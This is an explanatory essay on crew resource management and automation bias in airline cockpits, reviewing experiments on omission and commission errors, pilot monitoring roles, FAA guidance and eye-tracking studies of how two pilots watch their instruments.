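# Crew resource management, callouts and training against automation bias in teams

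## Automation bias and the origins of crew resource management

Crew resource management (CRM) is the training and practice that teach a crew to use all its people, information and equipment, which includes speaking up and checking one another's work. Airlines adopted it in the 1980s, after investigators traced accidents to crews rather than aircraft. Cockpits have since become more automated, and CRM now also has to teach crews to catch automation errors, because two trained people can look at the same wrong display and both accept it.

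Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more loosely as over-reliance on an automated system. The narrower definition has the advantage of specifying what people fail to do, which is check the other instruments.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is the omission error, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not alert them to it. For instance, an autopilot may fail to level off at the altitude the pilots set, and if no alert sounds, neither pilot may notice the aircraft climbing through it. US Airways instructors staged this failure in the simulator, and Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, warned that trainees would probably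 miss it the first time.

A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that the cockpit had five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

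### The same task with and without an aid

People also miss things when they have no aid, so the engine-fire trial does not show how much of the trouble comes from the automation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, the psychologist Skitka studied this by giving the same task to two groups of 40 students, one with an automated aid and one without.

The students performed a crude flight simulation on a desktop computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges for readings in a red zone, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft symbol passed a marked point on a map. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, contained 100 gauge and map events in total. One group also had a message panel that announced the events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the panel was not completely reliable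 but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The panel failed 12 times: it gave no message for six events, and it gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six. But the aid helped considerably when it was right, and the aided group performed better overall.

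| Mean correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a false instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The values in the two middle rows are six minus the mean number of errors, except for "about 6", which is the remainder of the unaided group's total.

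Skitka's discussion of these results wrongly gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65 percent. The group missed an average of 2.44 of them, so its accuracy was 59 percent. The 65 percent figure is the rate of commission errors (3.92 of 6). Aviation Today's account of the journal article on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), gives 65 percent as the error rate on false instructions, and reports that participants missed 41 percent of the unannounced events with the aid and 3 percent without it. In the article's abstract, Skitka and colleagues write that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided group did better over all 100 events.

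The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost them about 6 where it did not. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on about one event in five, assuming people kept using it the same way, which they might not. Counting correct responses also treats every event as equally important. In a cockpit, one unnoticed descent below a safe altitude matters more than many prompt button presses, so an aid that improves the average can still make a flight more dangerous.

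The students underestimated the panel's reliability in announcing events, putting it at about 81 percent when it was 94 percent. But those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The students answered those questions after the trials, so some may have been describing what they had just noticed themselves doing.

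Unlike airline pilots, the students had only ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake. But the engine-fire trial suggests that professionals make commission errors too. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75 percent of crews with an automatic-sensing checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with a paper one. The experiment also lacked the second pilot found in real cockpits, but when Skitka later tested students in pairs, they made as many errors as students working alone.

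### The cockpit and its automation

An airliner's cockpit holds a captain, who has final authority, and a first officer. Older cockpits also held a navigator and a flight engineer, until computers and more reliable machinery removed the need for them, as Shively, Lachter and colleagues recount in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. The two pilots' division of work in flight does not depend on rank. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path, the systems and the other pilot, calls out deviations and intervenes if needed. Crews commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next.

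The autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight mode determines what this automation is controlling and to what target. For example, the autopilot may hold a chosen rate of descent in one mode and a chosen speed in another. Pilots select some modes, and others engage automatically, such as when the aircraft nears the altitude the crew has set.

The mode annunciator shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take over once some condition is met. On an Airbus it occupies five columns at the top of the main flight display. According to *Flight Mode Annunciators*, documentation from the flight-simulator project FlyByWire, active modes are green, armed modes are cyan, and a white box surrounds any new mode for ten seconds. Once the box disappears, a pilot who missed it has to notice that a word has changed.

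Pilots who are mistaken about which automation mode is active can work against their own aircraft. *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck*, from Singapore's aviation regulator (CAAS), gives the example of a pilot who makes a control input that would be right with the autopilot off, while the automatic thrust system is still engaged in an unsuitable mode. In all 50 cases that CAAS discusses, the pilots failed to bring the aircraft back to its intended path in good time. Because those flights were already in trouble, they don't show how often mode confusion occurs or how often crews correct it.

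Airlines try to keep both pilots' understanding the same through standard operating procedures, the operator's written rules for who does and says what, and when. These rules allow two pilots to fly together an hour after first meeting. Many of the rules specify what pilots must say. A callout is a required spoken statement of a value, a mode or a deviation, often with a required reply. A cross-check compares one person's action, or the automation's output, with a separate source of information. A challenge is a spoken objection to a colleague's action or to a deviation, and it calls for a correction.

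Writing a procedure down does not guarantee that crews will follow it. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), crews need to understand the reason for a procedure, it has to be practical, and instructors and managers have to show by their attitude that they want it followed. Otherwise, pilots perform it one way for the examiner and another way on ordinary flights. The FAA treats this double standard as a warning that the procedure itself may be at fault.

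### From captains' manners to managing error

By the 1970s, jet engines and better avionics had made mechanical failure a much rarer cause of accidents, and the crew caused most of the new ones. Shively and colleagues identify two of these accidents as landmarks. Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed in 1972 while its crew was preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear indicator. United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel at Portland, Oregon, in December 1978. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, listed the captain's failure to accept input from junior crew members and the flight engineer's lack of assertiveness among the causes of the United crash.

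NASA brought researchers and airlines together at a workshop in 1979, where the label "cockpit resource management" first came into use. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm recount what followed in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. United started the first comprehensive American program in 1981 and modeled it on a corporate management course. Pilots attended an intensive seminar and diagnosed their own managerial style. The early courses at United and elsewhere aimed to make captains less authoritarian and junior crew members more assertive, and many used games unrelated to aviation. In one, "Lost on the Moon", participants ranked supplies by their value for survival. Some pilots called the training "charm school". The criticism had some merit, because the courses recommended general ways of dealing with people but did not define what a pilot should do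 in the cockpit.

Later courses focused on how the group worked rather than on the individual's style, and "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management" (CRM). In the early 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff. Several also added modules on automation, in which pilots were taught to verify and acknowledge changes to its programming. Helmreich and colleagues suspected that the training's original purpose, reducing error, had been lost. When interviewers asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it trained them to work together better, with no mention of error.

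In the late 1990s, they proposed presenting CRM openly as error management. People will make errors whatever their training, and a crew has three chances to deal with each one: avoid it, trap it by noticing and correcting it before it has consequences, or limit its consequences. For example, a pilot may be about to enter a wrong waypoint into the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along its programmed route. A careful briefing on the approach may prevent the mistake. If it does not, a cross-check of the entry before the computer acts on it can trap the error. If that fails too, a pilot who keeps comparing the aircraft's position with the intended route may still turn away from high ground in time. Airlines now teach a version of this under the name threat and error management. Shively and colleagues note that it greatly changed how mistakes were regarded, since pilots had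 once suffered professionally for admitting them, while under the newer doctrine individual errors are expected and the crew is responsible for correcting them.

When a crew member enters the wrong waypoint, the computer carries out a human error. A false fire warning originates in the machine, so the crew have no colleague's mistake to challenge until someone acts on the warning. The founders of crew resource management (CRM) were concerned with human errors, and CRM's automation modules came a decade after the first courses.

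### The pilot not flying becomes the pilot monitoring

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA changed the term to "pilot monitoring" in its 2003 guidance, reasoning that it makes more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing, and that accident data and studies of crews pointed to the non-flying pilot's importance as a monitor. US Airways had already made the change. Sumwalt and colleagues, two of whom were captains there, explain that airlines had typically listed the second pilot's duties as handling the radio, operating the landing gear and flaps, and keeping the flight log, with monitoring as a secondary task. Daily incentives also discouraged monitoring. If a first officer watches the captain through a complicated taxi route and therefore loads the takeoff data late, the delay is visible, but the captain usually makes no error for the first officer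 to catch. The new name did not define what the job consists of, and the FAA's current guidance on that is in *Flightpath Management* (2022).

One pilot who survived a crash in the non-flying seat told one of the US Airways paper's authors, "If I had been watching the instruments I could have prevented the accident." The best-known figures on how often crew members fail to monitor or challenge each other's errors come from the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The Board reviewed the 37 cases (36 accidents and one incident) from its major airline investigations between 1978 and 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It identified 302 errors. Seventy of them were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, and these occurred in 31 of the 37 cases, or 84 percent. In 53 of the 70,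 the unchallenged error was one that the Board had named as a cause of the accident.

Crews were less likely to challenge some kinds of error than others. Poor tactical decisions, such as continuing an approach that the crew should have abandoned, made up 22 percent of the original errors but 40 percent of the unchallenged ones. Procedural slips made up 31 percent of the original errors but only 16 percent of the unchallenged ones. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA on the same study, offers an explanation. A first officer can point out a forgotten switch without argument, but questioning a captain's decision means questioning the captain's authority. Also, when the mistake is a failure to act, no particular moment calls for speaking up. The Board calls such a failure an "error of omission", but in automation bias an omission error means missing something that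 the machine did not announce.

The NTSB selected flights on which the crew had already failed, so the 84 percent figure cannot show how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights or how many accidents it prevents. The NTSB also could not tell from the records whether the silent pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet, and the two problems call for different training. In addition, the 70 failures were failures to catch a colleague's error, and pilots who monitor each other well may still both believe the same wrong display.

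## Whether a second person or an instruction to verify reduces automation errors

The crews in the NTSB's study failed to catch one another's errors. A second pilot might be better at catching the machine's errors, since questioning a fire warning doesn't risk offending a colleague. If two people each independently missed 30 percent of the problems that an aid fails to announce, both would miss the same problem only 9 percent of the time (0.30 × 0.30). But two people who trust the same display are not independent, and they will tend to miss the same problems.

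Skitka tested this in the second experiment of her NASA report. Earlier research on groups suggested that a second person could either reduce errors or increase them. People often perform better when others are present. In an experiment that Allport published in 1920, 93 percent of participants came up with more word associations in company than alone. Later work suggested that company strengthens people's dominant response, so it should help if that response is to watch their instruments. But people also put less effort into a task when they share it with a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Harkins and Szymanski found in 1989 that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they had to detect brief flashes on a screen, a task similar to monitoring gauges.

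### Students alone and in pairs

Skitka recruited 144 students, who worked as 48 pairs and 48 solo operators. They did the same desktop flight simulation as in her first experiment, but with four flights instead of eight. The message panel again failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking with the joystick and pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. The co-pilot also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

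The crews received one of three kinds of instruction:

- The "could verify" group heard that they could check the panel's instructions against the gauges and the map.
- The "must verify" group heard that they had to check every instruction.
- The "taught" group learned that people tend to rely too much on decision aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. They also had to check every instruction.

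As in the first experiment, all three groups knew that only the panel could be wrong. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with each of the panel's instructions.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. Neither working in a pair, nor the kind of instruction participants received, nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference. The prompt was unlikely to help because it appeared only when the panel displayed an instruction, and omission errors happen when the panel displays none. An order to check every instruction has the same limitation. Only the taught group was told to keep watching the gauges when the panel displayed no instruction, and that advice had no measurable effect either.

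Participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six false instructions, or 54 percent. Again, neither a partner nor the prompt made a significant difference. "Verify" accompanied every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't indicate which ones to doubt. The kind of instruction did affect how often participants followed it.

| Instruction to the crew | Mean commission errors (of 6) | Share of false instructions followed | Standard deviation |
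|---|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 64% | 1.61 |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% | 2.12 |
| Taught about the bias and told to verify | 2.59 | 43% | 1.72 |

The taught group made 1.25 fewer commission errors on average than the "could verify" group (2.59 versus 3.84), a reduction of about a third. Dividing that difference by the typical spread of scores within the two groups, √((1.61² + 1.72²)/2) = 1.67, gives a standardized effect size of 0.75. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

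### What the student results can support

Skitka reports that the taught group made reliably fewer commission errors than both other groups, but her published means and standard deviations support only one of those comparisons. She used Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing several groups at once. With 32 crews in each group, two groups must differ by about 1.1 errors to pass the test. The taught group and the "could verify" group differ by more than that, but the taught group and the "must verify" group differ by only 0.72.

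The report also misstates the overall test of instruction. It gives F = 12.80, where F is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them, but recalculating from the means and standard deviations gives about 3.8. The numerator alone is about 12.6, so Skitka may have printed it instead of the ratio. An F of 3.8 is still statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p is about 0.03), but it is much weaker evidence than an F of 12.80 would be.

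The group taught about the bias was also ordered to check, so the experiment can't show that the explanation works and the order doesn't. Compared with people who were only permitted to check, those given the order alone averaged 0.53 fewer errors, and those given both averaged a further 0.72 fewer. The experiment was too small to distinguish either step from chance; only the combined difference was distinguishable. The 95 percent interval for the order alone runs from about 1.5 fewer errors to 0.4 more, so an order to verify might help somewhat or not at all.

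Similar caution applies to the comparison of pairs with solo operators. The journal article on the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), says that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error, but the experiment only failed to find a difference. If solo operators missed 31 percent of the unannounced events and partners missed them independently, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 of the six on average. With 48 crews on each side, the experiment would have detected a drop that large about nine times in ten, so the partners were almost certainly not acting as independent observers. But it would have detected a drop of half an error only about a quarter of the time, so a partner may have helped a little.

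Published accounts also differ on which errors the teaching reduced. A 1998 conference abstract names omission errors, but the NASA report and the journal article both name commission errors, and the report supports this with means and standard deviations for each group. The abstract is probably mistaken.

### Why a partner may add little

Skitka did not measure how often each student looked at the gauges, so her experiment cannot show whether the partners were loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two later experiments that counted checks. Participants monitored an automated system and cross-checked its work, either alone or with a partner, while also doing other tasks. Some pairs expected an evaluation of only the team's performance, while others expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment.

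People in the team-only pairs made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer of the automation's failures. Together, the two members of a pair performed no better than one person working alone. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs performed better than one person.

Reduced effort probably does not explain the whole loss in the team-only pairs. If a person working alone finds 60 percent of failures, a partner who finds 25 percent fewer would find 45 percent. Two such partners would together find about 70 percent if their misses were unrelated (1 − 0.55²), which is still more than one person working alone. Reduced effort alone would cancel the pairs' advantage only if people working alone found about 89 percent of failures or more. Below that, either the partners also tended to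 miss the same failures, or the pairs had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

Skitka's co-pilots could easily loaf. They pressed no buttons, so the simulator could not record what they had noticed, and their only visible output was a set of multiplication answers. In this respect their job resembled that of the old "pilot not flying". When Aviation Today covered Skitka's first experiment, it added that people also loaf when their teammate is a computer. If so, even a solo operator with an automated aid can already leave the checking to the aid.

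The 2018 result suggests that individual accountability could restore the value of a second person, but the evidence from pilots is less clear. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel accountable as each flew a simulator alone. This had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Accountability may also matter more in pairs, because a pilot flying alone has no colleague to leave the checking to and so may loaf less in the first place.

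### Airline crews and the false engine fire

In the same 1998 experiment, a false engine-fire message led virtually all of the pilots to shut down an engine. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell then studied professional two-person crews at NASA's Ames Research Center and published the results in 2001. As in the student experiment, they tested training about automation bias and prompts to verify.

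*Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, summarizes this research without separating the individual studies. According to Wood, 19 of 20 experienced crews followed the false fire message and shut down an engine, although no other instrument indicated a fire. Mosier has since said that two crews left the engine running. On either count, a second pilot rarely prevented the error.

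The crew experiment had no solo pilots for comparison, as Skitka points out, so it cannot measure how much the second pilot contributed. In the 1998 experiment, which provides a rough comparison, nearly every solo pilot shut down an engine, so a second pilot had plenty of room to improve the result. Nearly every crew shut one down too. But with only 20 crews, the true shutdown rate for crews could be as low as about 75 percent, so a second pilot might prevent the error in as many as a quarter of cases. The experiment also presented a single dramatic event, and pilots may respond differently to less urgent messages.

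Wood reports that once the crews had decided to shut down an engine, they went through the shutdown procedure and did verify that they had the correct engine. They compared their own action with the message, but did not compare the message with the other signs of a fire. Their check protects against the serious error of shutting down the healthy engine when the other one is burning, but it cannot reveal that neither engine is on fire.

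Afterwards, many pilots, both solo and in crews, tended to remember other indications of fire that confirmed the message but had never been there. The researchers called this "phantom memory". By contrast, the two crews that left the engine running correctly reported that there were no other indications. Wood notes the implications for accident investigators, who rely on what pilots say they saw. Phantom memory also makes it harder to tell whether an instruction to verify has worked, because crews may sincerely report a check that they never made.

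The training and the prompts had no effect on the professional crews' omission errors either, but the importance of the event did. Pilots were more likely to notice that the automation had failed to capture an altitude than to notice an error with a radio call during cruise. The students' 31 percent may therefore overstate how often professionals would miss the most dangerous failures. But Wood reports that some pilots were reluctant to correct an automation error even after acknowledging that the aircraft was not doing what they expected. An instruction to verify cannot help those pilots, because they had already noticed the problem.

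### Failing to check and failing to take in

An instruction to verify should help more if people follow false messages because they never look at the other instruments than if they look and still decide to believe the computer. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine flying an airliner. In the scenario, they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges and with the nearest airport either close or far away.

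Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Some individuals leaned one way or the other. The most common average scores were +0.33 and −0.33, meaning 12 choices for one source and six for the other.

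Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not check the other sources, not because they check them and discount what they find. The result is consistent with that, but the exercise removed much of what makes checking difficult. The students had the conflicting readings written out for them, knew how reliable each source was, and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. People who weigh evidence sensibly under those conditions might still discount a gauge during an apparent emergency.

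A third possibility is that people look at the right instrument but do not take in what it shows. In 2008, Manzey and colleagues measured how long participants looked at the information that would have exposed an automation failure. Those who made a commission error had looked at it for less time than those who avoided one, and Manzey suggested that they had looked without seeing. Researchers who tracked pilots' eyes found that the pilots often failed to grasp a mode change even when they had looked directly at the mode annunciator. For these people, "verify" may be too vague an instruction. They could glance at the gauge, believe they had complied, and still follow the false message.

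### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In a 2010 review of research on automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This seems to conflict with the student experiment, in which teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "prevent". The taught students still followed 43 percent of the false instructions, even though they had just learned about this exact error and knew that the gauges were always right. There was also no detectable difference between them and the other participants in how many unannounced events they missed. So the training did not prevent automation bias. But the student experiment is some evidence that training can reduce one kind of error, so the review should not be taken to show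 that training has no effect.

That result could be due to chance. Skitka tested four factors (crew size, instruction, prompt and the order of the flights) against two kinds of error, and even if none of the factors had any real effect, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of the eight tests would pass the usual threshold. However, she had designed the instructions with commission errors in mind, so she did not find the effect by searching through the data. The teaching could also plausibly affect commission errors only, because a false instruction from the automation appears at a definite moment and gives a trained person something to check. Catching an unannounced event, which gives no such signal, requires steady attention to the gauges during a demanding tracking task.

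The results from professional crews do not support the student result. At most two crews left the engine running after the false fire message, so training cannot have protected many of them. But the experiment relied on a single false message that almost every crew followed, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement like the students', who rejected about one more false message in every six after training. It seems reasonable to expect a short lesson about automation bias to reduce commission errors modestly at best, and to have no effect on omission errors. In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka said that there were no quick and easy answers, and suggested pointing out the potential errors during training as the most immediate step. Letting trainees experience an aid's failures is a different kind of training from telling them about the bias.

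None of these experiments tested a structured procedure for catching automation errors. The student pairs had a few minutes of practice and a general responsibility to monitor. The co-pilot had no callouts to make, no set moment to read a particular gauge, and no agreed way to stop the pilot from pressing a button. A procedure might, for example, have required the co-pilot to read out the relevant gauge before the pilot acted on any instruction from the panel. The pair would then have had to consult a second source each time, and a missing readout would have been obvious to both.

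The professional crews were experienced and had surely practiced working as a crew at their airlines, but their ordinary training did not protect them from the false fire message. This counts against the idea that training and a second pilot are enough to catch a false warning. However, the check the crews are known to have made concerned which engine to shut down. The experiment did not compare them with crews who had to confirm the fire from a second indicator first, so it does not show whether a rule requiring that check would have kept the engine running.

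## Assigning a pilot to monitor

Skitka told her student co-pilots to share responsibility for the gauges, but she did not tell them when to look at the gauges or which other tasks to put off. Airlines define the monitoring pilot's job more closely. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (AC 120-71B, 2017) replaced the 2003 guidance that had introduced the title "pilot monitoring". As an advisory circular, it describes one acceptable way of working and is not binding. US regulations do require airlines to have procedures for the monitoring pilot and crews to follow them, but each airline writes its own.

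### Dividing the work between two pilots

A review cited by the FAA found that airline manuals did not always clearly define the roles of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. The FAA therefore asks airlines to state that at every moment one pilot is flying and the other is monitoring. The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path and energy (its combination of speed, height and thrust), and avoids distracting tasks even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring watches the path, energy and systems, and keeps up with air traffic control's instructions.

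Work unrelated to the flight path, such as messages to the company, should go to the pilot monitoring as far as possible. This protects the attention of the pilot flying at the expense of the pilot monitoring, who is also the one other people interrupt most. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, list the pilot monitoring's other duties: talking to controllers, dispatchers and cabin crew, running checklists, reporting the flight's progress, dealing with unexpected alerts and reprogramming the flight management computer. They conclude that this pilot will at times have no attention left for the flight path.

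The title "pilot monitoring" can also suggest that monitoring is one pilot's job. A working group of airlines, manufacturers, regulators and unions examined this problem in the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014). The guide quotes one major airline's definitions of the two roles, which told each pilot to let nothing distract from the primary responsibility but did not mention monitoring the flight path. The group proposed making the flight path both pilots' primary responsibility, and the radio, aircraft systems and other work secondary.

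The guide uses a simple turn to show how much the two jobs overlap. With the autopilot on, the pilot monitoring reads the controller's instruction back over the radio. The pilot flying turns a knob to the new heading and selects the mode that will follow it. Both pilots then check that the heading is right, that the mode annunciator shows the right mode, and that the aircraft is turning. With the autopilot off, the pilot monitoring turns the knob and selects the mode, while the pilot flying steers. Both still make the same three checks.

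In 2017, the FAA made the pilot monitoring responsible for monitoring the aircraft's path and energy. Its 2022 guidance, which remains active, gives that responsibility to both pilots and adds that each must know the aircraft's current and desired path and be able to fly it by hand. The United States presented a draft of this guidance to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*. In *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, also called for renewed attention to monitoring by both pilots.

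### Exchanging roles and returning from a break

If the pilot flying has to do something distracting, such as sort out a complicated problem with the company, the two pilots should swap roles first. One assigns control aloud and the other accepts it aloud, with a short briefing on the state of the aircraft. The spoken acceptance matters because the autopilot can keep the aircraft flying steadily even if each pilot thinks the other is in charge of it, so neither may notice that the handover failed.

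Shorter lapses in monitoring need a less formal procedure. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that pilots announce when they stop monitoring, for example with "I'm going head-down to review the approach plate", and again when they resume. The other pilot then knows to look at the instruments more often in the meantime. On resuming, the pilot should confirm the aircraft's pitch and power, restate any altitude limit and verify new clearances.

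Under the 2017 circular, the pilot flying briefs a colleague returning to the seat on the aircraft, its systems and the controllers' current instructions. In 2022 the FAA added the aircraft's intended path and energy state to the list. The briefing should also cover the active modes, because the returning pilot will not have seen them change. The FAA also recommends that pilots talk through the state of the flight deck after a distraction in the seat, such as a call from a flight attendant.

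However, a briefing can pass on a mistake. If the pilot flying wrongly believes that the autopilot will level off at 10,000 feet, the returning pilot comes to believe it too. The returning pilot therefore has to check the instruments as well as listen, ideally before accepting the account.

Assigning a pilot to monitor requires two pilots in the cockpit. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has warned in a safety bulletin that if a pilot alone in the cockpit becomes incapacitated, the aircraft may fly on unmonitored for a long time. On long flights, a relief pilot may take the resting captain's place. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2025) advises airlines to set a minimum level of experience for first officers who do this, and to give relief pilots the CRM training that new captains receive. It gives the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 as the reason. That flight's captain was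 on a rest break when the trouble began.

Manufacturers and airlines have also explored leaving one pilot alone during cruise while the other rests. ALPA, a pilots' union, campaigns against the idea. Its *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) reports that leaders of EASA, the European regulator, have conceded that nobody has shown it to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

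### Moving other work out of risky phases

A procedure can take a pilot away from monitoring at a busy moment. One airline required an announcement to passengers whenever the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. While one pilot made the announcement, the other had to handle the flight path alone, just when controllers were likely to assign a new radio frequency or altitude. The crew might also be changing speed, because US rules limit aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The airline dropped the announcement when it reviewed its procedures. The FAA uses the case to urge other airlines to look for procedures that cause the same problem.

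The Flight Safety Foundation turned this idea into a scheme for planning a whole flight. The scheme divides the flight into "areas of vulnerability" according to how likely a deviation is, how serious it would be and how much time the crew would have to correct it.

| Vulnerability | Examples in flight | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Turns, speed changes, the last 1,000 feet before leveling off, flight close to the ground | Flight path only | Flight path, plus urgent tasks that are brief and unavoidable |
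| Medium | Steady climbs and descents, other flight below 10,000 feet | Flight path, with rare and very brief exceptions | Flight path first, plus essential tasks |
| Low | Level cruise above 10,000 feet | Flight path first, with a few other tasks | Flight path first, plus preparation and other tasks |

Even in areas of low vulnerability, one pilot should always be watching the flight path. The crew uses the quiet time for work that would otherwise fall in a busier phase. For example, they brief the approach before starting down, and leave meals, paperwork and chart-stowing for cruise. If a short flight never climbs above a few thousand feet, most of it may be highly vulnerable, so the crew should check the destination's weather and lay out the charts before starting the engines.

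Some tasks are unplanned. If an air-conditioning fault appears just after takeoff, the crew can leave it until a safer phase of flight. If a serious fault appears on final approach, they can abandon the approach and deal with it at a higher altitude. During a descent, they can make time by slowing down or asking a controller for a longer route. On the ground, they can stop and set the parking brake.

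Incident reports support the choice of phases. The working group examined 188 reports by pilots at a large US airline about events involving monitoring errors. Two-thirds of the errors occurred in climb, descent, approach or landing. Descent accounted for 52 errors and cruise for only 16, although cruise is often the longest part of a flight. Lapses in cruise may go unreported because they rarely have consequences, but that is also a reason to give them a lower priority.

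In a NASA review of 107 reports of interruptions and distractions, 69 percent of the neglected tasks were monitoring either the aircraft or the pilot flying or taxiing it. This is evidence that other work displaces monitoring, but not that the scheme prevents it. The working group based its recommendations on airline practice and its members' expertise, not on a trial. An FAA advisory committee on airline training, ACT ARC, endorsed the scheme in 2016.

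The scheme also doesn't specify how often a pilot should check the instruments. The guide distinguishes normal, elevated and high rates but gives no numbers for them. Its rule of thumb is to check often enough to catch a deviation before it becomes serious.

### Where the two pilots look

Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, measured what pilots watch in practice, which even clear role definitions do not show. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews from two British airlines, each a captain and a first officer, wore eye-tracking glasses in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew four arrivals into London Heathrow in cloud, with recorded radio traffic. Each pilot flew one arrival with the autopilot and one by hand, and monitored one of each. Jarvis varied the order between crews so that practice would not favor any one arrangement.

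The analysis covered 375 seconds of each arrival, ending about a minute before the aircraft reached the radio beam that guides it to the runway. Jarvis added up how long each pilot looked at each instrument. The two most important were the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking, and the navigation display, which shows its position relative to the route. Jarvis excluded two captains because of eye-tracking problems, leaving 32 pilots.

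| Mean seconds out of 375 | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude display, pilot flying | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Attitude display, pilot monitoring | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Attitude display, both added together | 271.3 | 87.6 |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36.3 | 50.5 |
| Navigation display, both added together | 54.4 | 102.9 |

Pilots flying by hand spent more than half their time looking at the attitude display. With the autopilot on, they spent about an eighth of their time on it and looked at the navigation display almost three times as long as before. This is unsurprising, since the autopilot was holding the attitude. But the monitoring pilots did not compensate, as they also looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. With the autopilot on, the two roles did not differ significantly in how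 long they looked at either display.

Even if the two pilots never looked at the attitude display at the same moment, together they watched it for an average of 88 of the 375 seconds. Neither was looking at it for the other 287 seconds, or 77 percent of the time. Jarvis calls this "parallel monitoring" and suggests that it may explain some accidents that investigators have attributed to inadequate monitoring, because both pilots may have been actively monitoring the same places.

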